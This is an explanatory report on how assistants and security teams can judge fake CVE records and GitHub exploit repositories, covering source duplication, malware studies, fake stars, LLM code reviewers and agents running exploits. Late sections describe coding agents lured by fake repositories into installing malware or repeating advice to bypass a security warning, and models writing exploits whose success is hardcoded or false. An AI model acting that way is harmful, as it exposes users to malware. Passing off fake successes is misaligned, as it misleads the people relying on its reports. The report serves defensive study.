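Some sites do update their copies. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-51303 has been rejected* (2026) replaces the description with MITRE's reason for the rejection. But an assistant may still rely on an outdated copy in a search index. One index saved NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* on 27 July with the original description, so an assistant using that index could cite an official source for a claim the source had since withdrawn.

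A team that has disproved a record has the same problem in its own files. Noqta suggests marking the record "verified false" instead of "not yet patched" so that it does not come up again at the next audit.

### Why ten copies look like ten witnesses

A typical search system scores each passage separately against the question. Ten copies of one description get almost the same score, so if one ranks near the top, the others probably will too. If the assistant passes only the top ten passages to the model, the copies can push out a single page that contradicts them.

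A search for CVE-2026-51297 could miss the corrections that apply to it. Every copy of the record contains that exact identifier, but Hipp's first post named only CVE-2026-51302, which it described as one of "many dozen", and Coopersmith's message about the rejection listed no identifiers in its text.

The model can then make the problem worse by favoring repeated claims. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested how models choose between conflicting tables attributed to different sources. Repeating one table made every model more likely to favor it, by an average of 30 points on the paper's measure of source preference, even though the repetition added no new source. This could reverse the models' usual ranking of sources. The effect was stronger when the tables had no source labels. Telling the models to consider credibility and repetition reduced the effect but did not restore their original ranking.

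Removing duplicates before the model sees them therefore seems safer than asking the model to ignore them. Identical texts are easy to remove, but pages like ThreatCluster's *AI-Generated Fake CVEs Mislead SQLite Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) are harder. That page is a machine-written summary that lists five websites, including JFrog's and The Register's, but the finding that the flaws did not exist comes from JFrog.

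### Tracing copies and counting sources

An assistant or an analyst can trace a claim in five steps.

1. Write down one precise claim. "CVE-2026-51302 describes a real flaw" and "Red Hat scored it 10.0" have different origins, and the second was true for a time.
2. Look for each page's source in its links and data fields. OSV's record, for instance, names the CVE file from which a program generated it.
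3. Compare odd wording and odd facts. Several copies of CVE-2026-51302 contain the ungrammatical phrase "has a use-after-free vulnerability exists", which different authors would hardly have written independently.
4. Follow the trail to somebody who examined the software, and fetch the current version of that page.
5. Group the pages by origin and count the groups. A page with no traceable origin adds nothing to the count.

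A page that repeats a claim can still count as a separate source if its author also tested the claim. Red Hat's page on CVE-2026-51296 links to Hipp's post, but the company also reports its own analysis of the affected versions. Review by GitHub's curators adds some evidence too, but less than a test would, because GitHub's description of the review doesn't mention reproducing the flaw.

Suppose an assistant retrieves ten pages to find out whether CVE-2026-51302 is real.

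| Position | Pages | Origin | Independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 4: OSV, Invicti, Red Hat's ticket, the saved NVD page | The requester's advisory on GitHub | 1 |
| Invented | 5: Berger, Hyrax, Noqta, The Next Web, ThreatCluster | JFrog's reading of the code and tests | 1 |
| Invented | 1: Hipp | SQLite's lead developer, citing an analyst's report | 0 or 1 |

A simple vote among the pages happens to give the right answer, six to four. On 28 July, before Hipp and JFrog had published anything, the same method would have favoured the false record. Tracing the pages to their origins leaves one source for the false record and one or two against it. Hipp's post counts as a separate source only if the analysis he cited did not come from JFrog.

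The count of sources, one against one or two, is too close to settle the question, so the assistant has to compare the evidence. Anyone can confirm JFrog's finding by searching SQLite 3.41.0 for the function named in the advisory. The only evidence for the requester's claim is the advisory itself, and MITRE has withdrawn the CVE record that was based on it.

Language models make the third step harder because they can reword a description until it shares few phrases with the original. The facts usually change less than the wording, so a program that looks for copies should compare version numbers, dates, function names and line numbers as well as sentences. For example, the impossible release date for SQLite 3.41.1 would still connect a reworded page to its source.

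## How many public exploit repositories work, fail or carry malware

No published study seems to have run a large random sample of exploits from GitHub to see how many trigger the flaws they target. Researchers have instead searched repositories for malware, read their contents, or tried to reproduce flaws from written reports. The failure rates they reported range from about 2% to 72%, largely because the studies counted different things.

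### Counting malware

The Leiden estimate that about 10% of exploit repositories are malicious comes from *Beyond the Surface* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2022). The researchers looked for internet addresses on blocklists, commands hidden in encoded text, and Windows programs flagged as malicious by VirusTotal, which checks files and web addresses against many antivirus products.

In June 2023 the researchers published a revised figure of 899 malicious repositories out of 47,285, or 1.9%. They were still using the repositories they had downloaded in April 2022, so the fall doesn't show that GitHub had become safer. A stricter definition of "malicious" probably explains most of it. In the first version, a program that VirusTotal flagged counted as malicious unless VirusTotal linked it to the CVE that the repository named. The revised method excluded known legitimate attack tools, which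 often come with exploits and which antivirus products flag because criminals use them too. The researchers also read the code around suspicious internet addresses, since an address may appear only in a comment or a usage example.

Both versions counted forks, which are copies that GitHub links to the original repository. In the first version, all 41 repositories with malicious commands in hexadecimal code came from one experiment. The security researcher Curtis Brazzell had set it up to see how many people would run an exploit without reading it, and other users had copied his code.

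The same three researchers later built a tool to help analysts find malicious exploits (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2025, *SecurePoC*). They tested it on repositories for CVEs from 2016 to 2024. After they removed duplicates with identical contents, 20,423 of the 92,602 repositories remained.

SecurePoC first searches each repository for compiled programs, web addresses, public IP addresses and encoded text. An exploit's author can't know which system a user will test, so a fixed public address in the code is suspicious. The tool then looks up the programs and addresses on VirusTotal. It also checks the IP addresses on AbuseIPDB, a database of addresses reported for abuse. It leaves the encoded text for an analyst to judge.

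These lookups flagged something in 1,973 repositories, again close to 10%. An experienced analyst then checked a random sample to see how many warnings were right. VirusTotal had flagged 101 of the 312 sampled repositories that contained programs or web addresses, and the analyst confirmed malware in 33 of those 101. The evidence was weak or questionable for 156 of the 172 flagged programs and 82 of the 109 flagged web addresses. An assistant that rejected everything VirusTotal flagged would therefore reject about two apparently harmless repositories for each malicious one.

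The researchers applied the rate of 33 in 312 to all 4,839 repositories with programs or web addresses and estimated that 508 were malicious, or 2.5% of the collection. Because the estimate depends on only 33 confirmed cases, sampling error alone could put the share anywhere from about 1.8% to 3.4%. The researchers consider 2.5% a lower bound because it leaves out IP addresses, encoded text and any file that VirusTotal did not flag.

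They also checked 100 repositories in which SecurePoC had found nothing. None was malicious, although three contained encoded material that the tool had missed. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because if 3% of such repositories were malicious, a sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in 20. At that rate, the nearly 13,900 repositories without a warning would include more than 400 undetected malicious ones.

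### Repositories with no exploit in them

*Exploring the landscape of CVE-related Proof-of-Concepts published on GitHub* (2026), a later thesis by Robin The, one of the three researchers, studies how people publish and copy exploit repositories but doesn't measure malware. Its two snapshots from 2024 contained 93,621 repositories, or 87,832 after merging. About 85% of these were forks, and only 19,988 had distinct contents.

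Robin The read 150 repositories by hand to test whether GitHub identifies programming languages correctly. Twenty of them (13%) contained no exploit, but instead held things like fixes, deliberately vulnerable test programs, or honeypots, which imitate a vulnerable system to attract attackers. The true share is probably higher, because the sample took 15 repositories for each of ten languages and so left out those in which GitHub had detected no language. That group made up 30% of the repositories that were not forks, and would include any that contained only text.

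VulnCheck's exploit developers review new GitHub repositories and choose which to include in the company's data. According to Peterson, they accepted about 51% in the past couple of years, but about 45% in 2026 up to mid-August. The most common reason for rejection is that a repository contains no exploit. It may be an empty placeholder, a summary of the flaw (often written by AI), or a script that only checks whether a system is vulnerable. The second most common reason is that the repository contains machine-written code that looks like an exploit but doesn't work.

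Outright malware is a small share of what the team reviews. The team also rejects repositories that link to paid downloads, contain deliberately unreadable code, or are forks. Peterson suspects that most of the unreadable code is malicious too, but gives no percentages for any of these groups.

Some of the rejected 55% are therefore useful. One of Peterson's examples is a script that checks for CVE-2026-0265, a login bypass in Palo Alto Networks' firewall software. If the script works, it may be what a defender needs. A fork of a working exploit works as well as the original.

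VulnCheck sells curated exploit data, so it benefits when customers distrust free alternatives. Peterson warns that many commercial products take in GitHub exploits without filtering them. The article doesn't list the rejected repositories for outsiders to check. The drop from 51% to 45% could also partly reflect stricter reviewing. The ranking of the faults is easier to believe, because a company that wanted to alarm its customers would be unlikely to play down malware.

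### A fake exploit for libssh2

CVE-2026-55200 is a flaw in libssh2, a library that programs use to make encrypted SSH connections. It lets an attacker write data outside the memory set aside for that data. Somebody published a valid exploit the day after disclosure, and AI-written repositories followed. Peterson says such repositories nearly always appear when a flaw gets public attention and a working exploit exists.

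One of these repositories had a description that repeated the CVE record at greater length. Its code could pass for an exploit at a quick glance, but Peterson found two problems with it:

- An exploit for this type of flaw would normally prepare specific memory locations or instructions, or at least try to crash the program. This one waited for the target to connect back and hand over control, but had none of the preparation that would make the target do so.
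- The vulnerable code only handles data sent with a particular encryption method, called chacha20-poly1305. The supposed exploit used no encryption, so its data would never have reached the flaw.

Anyone who knows how memory flaws work can see the first problem, but spotting the second takes some research into this particular flaw. Peterson says reviewers seldom need to do that much research, because few fakes are as convincing as this one. A team that ran the fake exploit against a vulnerable server would see only a program waiting for a connection that never came.

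### Reproducing flaws from public reports

For *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 470,921 exploit reports from 13 platforms and randomly chose 150 CVEs that had at least one report. Two groups of security researchers each tried to reproduce all 150 flaws. Using only the reports, they reproduced 42 (28%). Extra work raised the total to 118 (78.7%).

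The participants achieved 27 of the 76 additional successes by combining information from several reports. For the other 49, they used language models such as GPT-4o to supply missing details, diagnose errors or rewrite outdated code. With today's models, they might well succeed more often.

Reports that supplied code were easier to use than those that described steps for a person to carry out. The groups directly reproduced 34 of 83 flaws with code and 8 of 67 with manual steps. (The paper gives the first rate as 51%, but its own counts make it 41%.)

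The researchers also trained a program to look for essential information in about 456,000 of the reports. It found the software version in 82% of them, the test platform in 72% and the steps for triggering the flaw in 58%. Only 0.8% had a success check, which shows whether the exploit triggered the flaw through an observation such as a crash report or a changed file. None of the platforms explicitly requires such a check, and many accept only text.

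That 0.8% may be too low. People marked 88 success checks in the random set of 480 reports that the researchers used to test their program. If no report had more than one, about 18% of the reports had one. Even at that rate, readers of most reports would have to work out for themselves what counts as success.

Failures to reproduce a flaw often had little to do with the exploit. In 22 of the 32 cases that neither group could reproduce, they couldn't set up the software, for example because it was closed source or the vulnerable version was no longer available. Eight more failed because the reports were incomplete. The paper gives reasons for only 71 of the 108 initial failures, and attributes 47 of those 71 to incomplete reports.

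These results are weak evidence about GitHub, which supplied 5,444 of the reports (just over 1%) and doesn't appear in the breakdown of missing information. The largest source was Red Hat's bug tracker, with about 176,000 reports.

### Why the rates differ

| Source | What it examined | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Yadmani and colleagues, first version | 47,313 repositories, including forks | Signs of malware | 10.3% |
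| El Yadmani and colleagues, 2023 revision | 47,285 repositories from the same download | Signs of malware, under stricter rules | 1.9% |
| El Yadmani and colleagues, SecurePoC | 20,423 repositories with distinct contents | Malware, estimated from a checked sample | 2.5% |
| The | 150 repositories in ten languages | No exploit | 13% |
| Peterson | New GitHub repositories in 2026 | Rejected for any reason | About 55% |
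| Dang and colleagues | 150 CVEs with public reports | Not reproduced from the reports alone | 72% |
| Dang and colleagues | The same 150 CVEs | Not reproduced after extra work | 21% |

These categories overlap, so their rates cannot be added together. A malicious repository can contain a working program. For example, VulnCheck's team once found a copy of its own vulnerability scanner to which somebody had added malicious code.

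The Leiden collections end in August 2024, so they exclude the wave of AI-written repositories that VulnCheck noticed in 2025. They also include only repositories that were still online when the researchers downloaded them, sometimes years after publication. By then, an address that once served malware may have changed hands and look harmless.

VulnCheck reviews repositories when they are new, so it can catch malware that later disappears. It reports malicious repositories to GitHub, which Peterson says removes almost all of them, usually within a week. El Yadmani and colleagues at Leiden saw much less enforcement. They first reported their findings in October 2022, but by March 2025 GitHub had removed only five of the 92,602 repositories in their collection for breaking its terms of service. Owners had taken down another 7,843, and nobody knows how many of those contained malware.

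### Five repositories for one CVE

Suppose an assistant finds five repositories for a CVE, and each has a 45% chance of being valid, independently of the others. There is about a 98% chance that at least one is invalid (1 − 0.45⁵) and a 59% chance that at least three are. There is also a 95% chance that at least one is valid, so the search is usually worthwhile if someone can tell which repositories are valid.

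Malware is rarer, but the risk grows with the number of repositories run. If 2.5% of repositories are malicious, a team that runs five independent ones without checking them has a 12% chance of running at least one that is malicious, and a team that runs 100 has a 92% chance.

Real search results are rarely independent, because people often copy exploits. Robin The found 4,669 repositories that named Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, and 4,261 of them were forks. The median family of forks had four repositories, and the largest had 1,081. If all five repositories in the example contain the same code, either they all work or they all fail. The table compares the two extremes, with "valid" meaning that the code works.

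| Outcome | Five independent repositories | Five copies of one |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is invalid | 98% | 55% |
| Most are invalid | 59% | 55% |
| None is valid | 5% | 55% |
| The server is vulnerable even though all five failed | 5% | 35% |

The last row assumes that the server had a 50% chance of being vulnerable before the test and that a valid exploit always succeeds against a vulnerable server. Under those assumptions, five independent failures are strong evidence that the server is safe, but five failures from copies of the same exploit count as only one test and leave a 35% chance that the server is vulnerable. The true risk is higher in both cases because valid exploits can also fail when the test setup is wrong.

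The 45% is an average across many CVEs. A famous flaw like the one in libssh2 may have one good exploit among many fakes. Those fakes can fail together even if they aren't forks, because people often made them by giving a model only the same short CVE description.

An assistant can remove some copies by following GitHub's fork links, and can find identical files uploaded separately by comparing their contents. An exact comparison will miss a copy if even one line has changed. Copying is also a problem on other platforms. Dang and colleagues found duplicate submissions for 15.8% of the CVEs with several text reports.

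Searching by CVE identifier can also bring up code for a different flaw. The researcher Robin The examined 70 forks that named a different CVE from the original repository. In 46 of them the new identifier belonged to a related flaw, often the next number in sequence, and in the other 24 it was unrelated or invalid. Some owners had added new code, but many had changed only the name or description. Several people had copied an exploit for CVE-2017-10271 and renamed it CVE-2017-10272. An assistant searching for the second flaw could therefore find several matching repositories that all contain code for the first.

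## Judging an exploit repository before using it

An assistant that finds several exploit repositories for one CVE has to decide which to examine closely. Attackers have faked the details on GitHub that it might use as shortcuts, including the number of forks and stars, the age of the owner's account, the owner's name and photograph, and the repository's description. Some have also built malware into code that a reader might recognise.

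### Names, descriptions and borrowed code

In May 2023 VulnCheck's researchers found a repository presented as an exploit for an unknown flaw in the messaging app Signal. GitHub removed it, and an almost identical one appeared the next day under another account. Baines describes in *Fake Security Researcher GitHub Repositories Deliver Malicious Implant* how the attacker then invented a company, High Sierra Cyber Security, and set up accounts for its supposed staff. The profile Baines shows had a headshot, followers, a Twitter account and a link to the company's website. VulnCheck's researchers recognised the man in the photograph, who worked for the security company Rapid7. Most readers would not have recognised him, but anyone could have noticed that the website link was dead.

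An attacker can also use fake accounts to make a repository look popular. Datadog Security Labs' *Getting a taste of your own medicine* (2024) covers 49 trojanised repositories, many named after real CVEs, from an attacker it calls MUT-1244. Dozens of accounts starred and forked each other's repositories. Most of the accounts were only a month or two old, had no legitimate activity and used AI-generated portraits. Feedly and Vulnmon, two services that collect threat information, listed several of the repositories automatically, which made them look more legitimate. The victims included professional security testers, who lost private keys and cloud credentials.

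A polished description takes little effort to produce. In late 2025 the security company Kaspersky found 15 repositories whose supposed exploits installed WebRAT, a program that steals data and gives attackers access to the computer, according to TechRadar's *Dangerous WebRAT malware now being spread by GitHub repositories*. ThaiCERT's *New WebRAT Malware Campaign Disguises Itself as Fake Vulnerability Exploit Code* (2025) adds that the descriptions were probably AI-generated. They included details about the flaws that anyone can get from a CVE record. Red Hot Cyber quotes Kaspersky as saying that the attackers chose some flaws that already had working exploits and some that had none. When a flaw has no working exploit, a search may return only the fake, with nothing to compare it to.

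Code adapted from a genuine exploit can also be malicious. Four days after the disclosure of CVE-2023-40477, a flaw in the file archiver WinRAR, somebody uploaded a supposed exploit for it. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, traced the code to a public exploit for GeoServer, a program that serves map data. The attacker had removed comments and network settings that hinted at its original purpose, changed "geoserver" to "exploit", and added lines that downloaded malware under the comment "Check dependency". These edits broke the script, but it crashed only after the malicious lines had run. A user would have seen an error message and might have assumed the exploit just didn't work. A demonstration video linked from the description had 121 plays about seven hours after the attacker uploaded it.

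The person who republished VulnCheck's scanner for a flaw in Juniper equipment changed even less. Peterson reports that the copy had one extra function, which assembled a download command from single letters so the command never appeared as readable text. Someone who recognised VulnCheck's work would have had good reason to trust most of the file.

Attackers can also fake identities at scale. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes FakeGit, a campaign of about 7,600 malicious repositories under roughly 6,600 profiles. The repositories imitated AI tools, business software and other ordinary projects, but the same methods would work for exploits. One profile copied an established developer's details and used a name that differed by a single character. A fake version of a collection with more than 67,000 stars had 63 stars and 18 forks, enough to look like a small, active project. The campaign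 averaged barely more than one repository per profile, so blocking each account after its first malicious repository would have removed few others.

### The market for fake stars

Merchants sell GitHub stars, often in batches of at least 50. To measure the trade, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, built a tool called StarScout and ran it on a public archive of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which included 326 million stars. StarScout looks for two patterns:

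- An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again.
- A group of at least 50 accounts stars the same set of at least 10 repositories, and each repository gets stars from at least 25 of those accounts within 30 days.

Honest users can match these patterns by chance, and fake accounts also star famous projects to look legitimate. The researchers kept only repositories where suspected fake stars exceeded 50 in a single month, made up most of that month's stars, and accounted for more than 10% of the all-time total.

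StarScout found 6.0 million suspected fake stars before filtering. After filtering, 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts remained. In July 2024, the worst month, 16.7% of repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign.

The researchers tested StarScout on a known malware campaign to estimate how much it misses. It found 688 of the campaign's 847 repositories (81%) and 76% of its accounts. They could not measure its false positive rate, because outsiders cannot prove that a star is fake. They cite as indirect evidence that 90% of the repositories it flagged had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%.

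These results are of little help in estimating how many exploit repositories have fake stars. Most of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. StarScout also excludes repositories with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars, and a new exploit can look popular with far fewer.

Account age is a weak test. In the study, accounts that starred repositories in coordinated groups had been active for about as long as ordinary accounts that star repositories. About 15% of all accounts in the campaigns had fairly realistic histories, including code uploads and their own repositories, though some of these may belong to real people.

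Fake stars attracted some real ones for up to two months, about a fifth as many as real stars did, and were associated with fewer real stars after that. The later drop would hardly matter to someone spreading malware, since 84% of the repositories with fake-star campaigns were active for less than ten days.

Outsiders now have less information for spotting campaigns that use fake stars. GitHub limits the list of who starred a repository to its administrators and collaborators, because spammers were harvesting the names (*Upcoming access restrictions to public API endpoints and UI views*, 2026). As a partial replacement, it provides star counts over time without identities (*New API endpoint provides privacy-safe star history data*, 2026). An assistant can still notice that a repository gained 50 stars in one afternoon, but it can no longer use GitHub's list to check whether those stars came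 from empty accounts.

### What popularity predicts

Leiden's GitHub Popularity Metric ranks CVEs by the number of distinct users involved with their exploit repositories. Akhoundali and colleagues found that a threshold of 12 users best identified exploited flaws. Of the 2,012 CVEs that reached it, 873 (43%) were on lists of known exploited vulnerabilities, compared with about 18% of all CVEs that had an exploit repository.

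The popularity threshold caught 62% of the known exploited CVEs that had a repository, but only 19% of all known exploited CVEs, because most had no repository. A popular repository is therefore a useful reason to look at a flaw sooner, but the lack of one is little evidence that the flaw is safe.

The researchers also argue that the metric predicts exploitation. For 412 CVEs in CISA's KEV catalogue, they compared the busiest 30 days on GitHub before and after CISA listed the flaw, and found an average of 176 interactions before and 14 after. This comparison is limited because they included only CVEs with some activity in the 30 days before the listing. And because CISA lists a flaw only once there is evidence of attacks, the attention on GitHub may have come after the first attacks.

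Akhoundali and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use fake stars to make unimportant CVEs look urgent and waste defenders' time, but they did not test this. They suggest raising the threshold, since each user can add only one point. But merchants usually sell at least 50 stars from 50 accounts, which would take a CVE well past 12. EPSS's version counts total stars, forks and watches without checking for distinct users, so one account can add several points. EPSS combines this count with many other signals, and nobody seems to have published how far a purchase would move the final score.

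Peterson observes that fake AI-written exploits attract few stars, which suggests that most people who find them are not fooled. However, he gives no comparable figures for genuine exploits of the same age, and a new genuine exploit may have no stars either. A minimum star count would therefore remove many fakes, but also the newest genuine code, which is often what a team needs most.

Fake exploit repositories can raise a CVE's ranking even if nobody stars them. Creating a repository counts as an interaction, so twelve people who each publish a worthless exploit are enough to reach the threshold. The researchers checked 200 repositories by hand and found almost no irrelevant ones, but they counted scanners, patches, suspicious code and repositories with no functional code as relevant.

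High star counts can mislead. The Exploit Intelligence Platform, a commercial exploit database, cites a supposed Windows exploit with 280 stars that would erase the user's files. The exploit's author openly describes it as a decoy meant to teach people to read code before running it, so some of the stars may come from people who liked the lesson, which an assistant can't tell from the count alone.

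### A reading order

Someone can check a repository in five steps without running any of its code. The steps go roughly from the quickest to the most skilled, and a bad enough finding at any step can end the review.

1. **Origin of the link.** It is safer to start from the supplier's advisory or the finder's own website and follow the link to the repository than to search GitHub by CVE number. This helps against lookalike profiles such as FakeGit's, because a link from the real developer leads to the real account. A listing on a site that collects exploits automatically adds nothing, as Feedly and Vulnmon's listings of MUT-1244's repositories show.

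2. **Account history.** He and colleagues found that accounts in fake-star campaigns rarely took part in discussions, reported bugs or proposed changes to other people's code. These activities are harder to fake than stars, so they are better evidence of a real person. Their absence is only a weak warning, since an honest researcher may use a new account. It also helps to look at the name attached to each code change. All of MUT-1244's malicious changes carried the same one, which connected repositories that seemed to have different owners.

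3. **Dependencies.** The reader lists every package that the code installs and asks why the exploit needs it. Some of MUT-1244's repositories contained no malware themselves but installed a malicious package from npm, the JavaScript package collection. Build files need the same attention. In other repositories from the same attacker, the exploit was genuine and probably worked, but a backdoor sat in the middle of a 45,000-line configuration script.

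4. **Encoded or compiled content.** Genuine exploits often contain encoded data, because they have to send something unusual to the target. The reader therefore has to find out whether the code sends the data to the target or runs it on the user's own machine. Peterson describes a fake exploit for the web hosting software cPanel that decoded a block of text twice and then ran the result locally. MUT-1244 hid some of its malware in PDF files, which an exploit script extracted and ran. If nobody can explain a block of data or a compiled program, the safest choice is to leave the repository alone.

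5. **Agreement between the code and the advisory.** The code should reach the vulnerable part of the right product in the way the advisory describes. The WinRAR flaw is triggered when somebody opens a malicious file, so an exploit has to produce such a file, and a script adapted from an attack on a web server has no obvious reason to do so. The fake libssh2 exploit failed this test because it never used the encryption method that the vulnerable code handles.

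Antivirus lookups can support the fourth step but can't replace it. The High Sierra repositories delivered separate Windows and Linux programs. On VirusTotal, 43 of 71 antivirus products flagged the Windows program, but only 3 of 62 flagged the Linux one.

A repository can pass the fifth step and still be unsafe, because a trojanised exploit can also work. When the code is copied from a well-known project, the reader can compare it with the original line by line. This would have exposed the function added to the copy of VulnCheck's scanner.

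### What a language model reviewer catches and misses

A language model can do much of this reading. *MalTotal* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the best test results. Its tool first looks for calls to sensitive functions, such as those that run commands, open network connections or read files. It then collects the code that leads to each call and asks the model DeepSeek-V3 whether the excerpt is malicious. The researchers tested the tool on packages and repositories that people had already classified.

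| Language | Share of its warnings that were correct | Share of malicious samples it found |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 95.7% | 96.9% |
| JavaScript | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| Go | 95.9% | 87.5% |
| Java | 97.1% | 88.0% |
| PHP | 98.5% | 90.2% |

On 260 malicious packages published after its release, the model still found more than 92% in both Python and JavaScript, so it had probably not just memorised the samples.

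An exploit repository is harder to judge than most of these cases. The harmless samples for Go, Java and PHP were popular GitHub projects, which seldom look like attacks. A genuine exploit does look like an attack because it sends hostile data over a network and may run commands on the target.

The same researchers ran the tool on about 120,000 repositories that StarScout had identified as having suspicious star patterns, and it flagged 1,553. Human reviewers confirmed 564 as malicious and rejected 502 as false alarms, many of them remote administration tools and similar programs. They set aside the other 487 because the repositories' descriptions said they were for penetration testing, security research or malware collection. Most exploit repositories would belong in that group, and the researchers don't report how many of the 487 attacked their own users.

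Zhao and colleagues report that the tool does not examine malicious dependencies and that it missed an attack in which the visible code launched a script stored in another file. The tool would therefore not examine MUT-1244's npm packages. It could also miss MUT-1244's backdoored configuration script, since it is designed for the five languages in the table. It would have had a better chance of detecting the repositories where a Python exploit openly decoded a block of text, saved it and ran it.

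The model missed more malicious code when it read whole repositories than when it read short excerpts that people had chosen by hand. In a preliminary test on 250 malicious samples, a quarter of the repositories were too long for the model to read whole, and it missed 4.1% of the rest. With the excerpts, it missed 0.5%. The gap was widest for JavaScript, where it missed 16.3% with whole repositories and 2.0% with excerpts. Newer models accept much longer inputs, so fewer repositories would be too long for them, but irrelevant code might still make them miss malicious code.

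Other evidence on model reviewers is more limited. In *Unveiling A Hidden Risk* (2024), ChatGPT labelled 9,294 repositories as malicious, and a manual check of 100 of them found 85% correct. The paper does not report a similar check for malicious repositories that ChatGPT missed. The Exploit Intelligence Platform used a model to read more than 70,000 exploits and says the model spotted encoded malware, lookalike letters in file names and falsified timestamps, but it publishes no error rates. It reports dozens of confirmed trojans and hundreds of suspicious repositories. The confirmed trojans are a much smaller share than the Leiden estimate of 2.5% for GitHub, perhaps because the platform includes safer sources or the model misses some.

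It can be hard to tell whom a program attacks. One of the platform's examples, supposedly an exploit for a minor Linux flaw, displays a fake password prompt and sends what the user types to a fixed address. In the version the platform printed, that address is 127.0.0.1, which always means the machine running the program, so the passwords would not have gone to anyone else unless somebody changed the address. The program could be an unfinished trap or a tool that its author expected users to configure.

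Models also check repositories inconsistently when the check is only part of their task. Island asked the coding agent Claude Code to find a free add-on and give installation instructions. In one run, it recommended a harmless repository but offered a malicious one as an alternative and repeated the attacker's advice to click past a security warning. In other runs, it inspected the malicious repository and refused to recommend it. Island doesn't report the number of runs, so these results don't give a failure rate.

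It makes sense to have the model review the repository as a separate task, reading the code before the description. A useful review would identify which parts run on the user's machine and which are sent to the target, quote any suspicious lines, and list the files and dependencies the model did not read. That list matters even when the verdict is favourable, because the visible exploit code can look clean, as it did in the ChocoPoC attacks.

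## Letting an agent run exploit code it has found

Security teams run exploits to find out whether a flaw affects their own systems, to test whether a patch or workaround stops an attack, and to collect traces for detection rules. They are often in a hurry. YesWeHack, which sells security testing, tries to build a scan for each critical new flaw before attackers begin exploiting it widely, according to its article *Don’t eat the ChocoPoCs!* (2026). Like most makers of such scans, it starts from exploits that other people have shared. The company admits in the article that "urgency has a way of challenging good habits".

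### When a run is unnecessary

An agent can often tell whether a system is vulnerable by checking the installed version and its configuration, which takes seconds and doesn't require running a stranger's code. The full package version was enough for the sudo flaw on Debian 11, and the build options are enough for the curl flaw that affects only builds with Apple's component.

Running exploit code is more useful when the available facts don't show whether a system is vulnerable. For example, a team may have compiled the software with changes that nobody recorded, or a supplier may not say whether its appliance contains the vulnerable component. A team that can't install a patch yet may also want to know whether its workaround is effective.

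Before an agent runs an exploit, it helps to ask which results would change what the team does. If the team will install the patch regardless, running the exploit adds risk and delay without affecting the decision.

### ChocoPoC

On 25 June 2026, a GitHub user pointed YesWeHack's researchers to two exploits for a critical flaw in a plugin for Joomla, a system for building websites. The researchers checked the code, its authors and its dependencies before running anything. The second exploit's repository belonged to an account opened two weeks earlier. That exploit required an unfamiliar Python package, about a month old, which required another new package. The latter was described as a tool for colouring terminal text but came only as compiled code. VirusTotal reported no detections.

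The compiled code installed malware that YesWeHack calls ChocoPoC. It lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer and steals files, browser passwords and command histories. YesWeHack and the security company Sekoia found seven exploit repositories, published between November 2025 and June 2026, that delivered the malware. All seven named prominent flaws, including React2Shell and flaws in Fortinet, Ivanti and Check Point products.

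The exploit scripts looked almost entirely harmless because the malware was in a dependency of a dependency. A sandbox, an isolated environment for watching what a program does, could easily miss it too. The compiled code did nothing unless the name of a Python file already loaded matched that of the lure script, so someone who tested the package by itself or renamed the script first would have seen nothing suspicious. Even when the name matched, the malware didn't download its main program until the user next started Python.

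A sandbox run that shows no malicious behavior is weak evidence that an exploit is safe. Suppose that 2.5% of exploit repositories are malicious, as the Leiden researchers estimated, and that half of those show no malicious behavior in a sandbox. A clean run then lowers the risk only from 2.5% to about 1.3%. The one-half is an assumption, and attackers can raise it by designing their code to evade sandboxes.

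ChocoPoC also downloaded its main program from a legitimate online map service, so its traffic resembled ordinary use of that service. A filter that blocks only known malicious sites would probably have allowed the download.

The package with the compiled code had about 2,400 downloads. YesWeHack says this doesn't prove any infections, although the peaks in downloads followed the publication of the fake exploits. In an earlier case, a trojanised exploit for MongoBleed, a flaw in the MongoDB database, ended up inside a Chinese tool for testing databases. An agent that copies exploits into a team's shared tools could spread malware in the same way.

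### Agents that install malware

Attackers have also used a fake repository to get coding agents to install malware on developers' Windows computers, according to *Fake GitHub Repo Tricks AI Agents Into Installing SolanaCry Malware* (Ahmed, 30 October 2026). The attackers gained remote access through NetSupport, a remote-control program.

It is less clear whether a fake exploit has already infected an agent. YesWeHack describes ChocoPoC's targets as vulnerability researchers and penetration testers, and download counts can't show whether a person or an agent installed a package. An agent told to install an exploit's requirements and run the exploit would issue the same commands as a person, so ChocoPoC would probably have infected the agent too.

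### Exploits that report a false success

An agent can avoid running a stranger's exploit by writing its own, but models often write exploits that only appear to work. *I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a system called PoC-Gym. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and the open model gpt-oss-20b wrote exploits for 20 known flaws in Java projects, with up to ten rounds of feedback per run.

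An exploit passed if it finished without an error and printed an agreed success marker. In most runs, it also had to reach a point in the project's code that a model had chosen from the results of an automated code analysis.

Of 338 runs, 116 produced an exploit that passed. The researchers then reran these exploits, recorded which lines of code they executed, and compared those lines with the known location of each flaw. Only 65 reached the flaw, so 51 of the apparent successes, or 44%, did not execute the vulnerable code.

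Requiring the exploit to reach a chosen point seems to have helped. The share of apparent successes that were false fell from 58% (30 of 52) without that rule to 33% (21 of 64) with it. Some of the remaining false successes occurred because the chosen point was wrong. The models also received more information about the code in the runs with the rule, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

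An earlier version of the paper reports a higher figure, with 71.5% of the exploits found invalid on manual inspection. Its abstract applies this figure to successful and failed exploits together, but its discussion applies it only to successful ones. The revised version drops the figure, so 44% is safer to cite. However, 44% may be too low, because an exploit can reach the vulnerable code without triggering the flaw.

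The false successes included several recurring faults:

- Some exploits had a hardcoded outcome, meaning that they produced the expected result themselves. In one for Apache Dubbo, a framework for connecting services, the model wrote its own component for running scripts and ran the code there. Dubbo's vulnerable code played no part.
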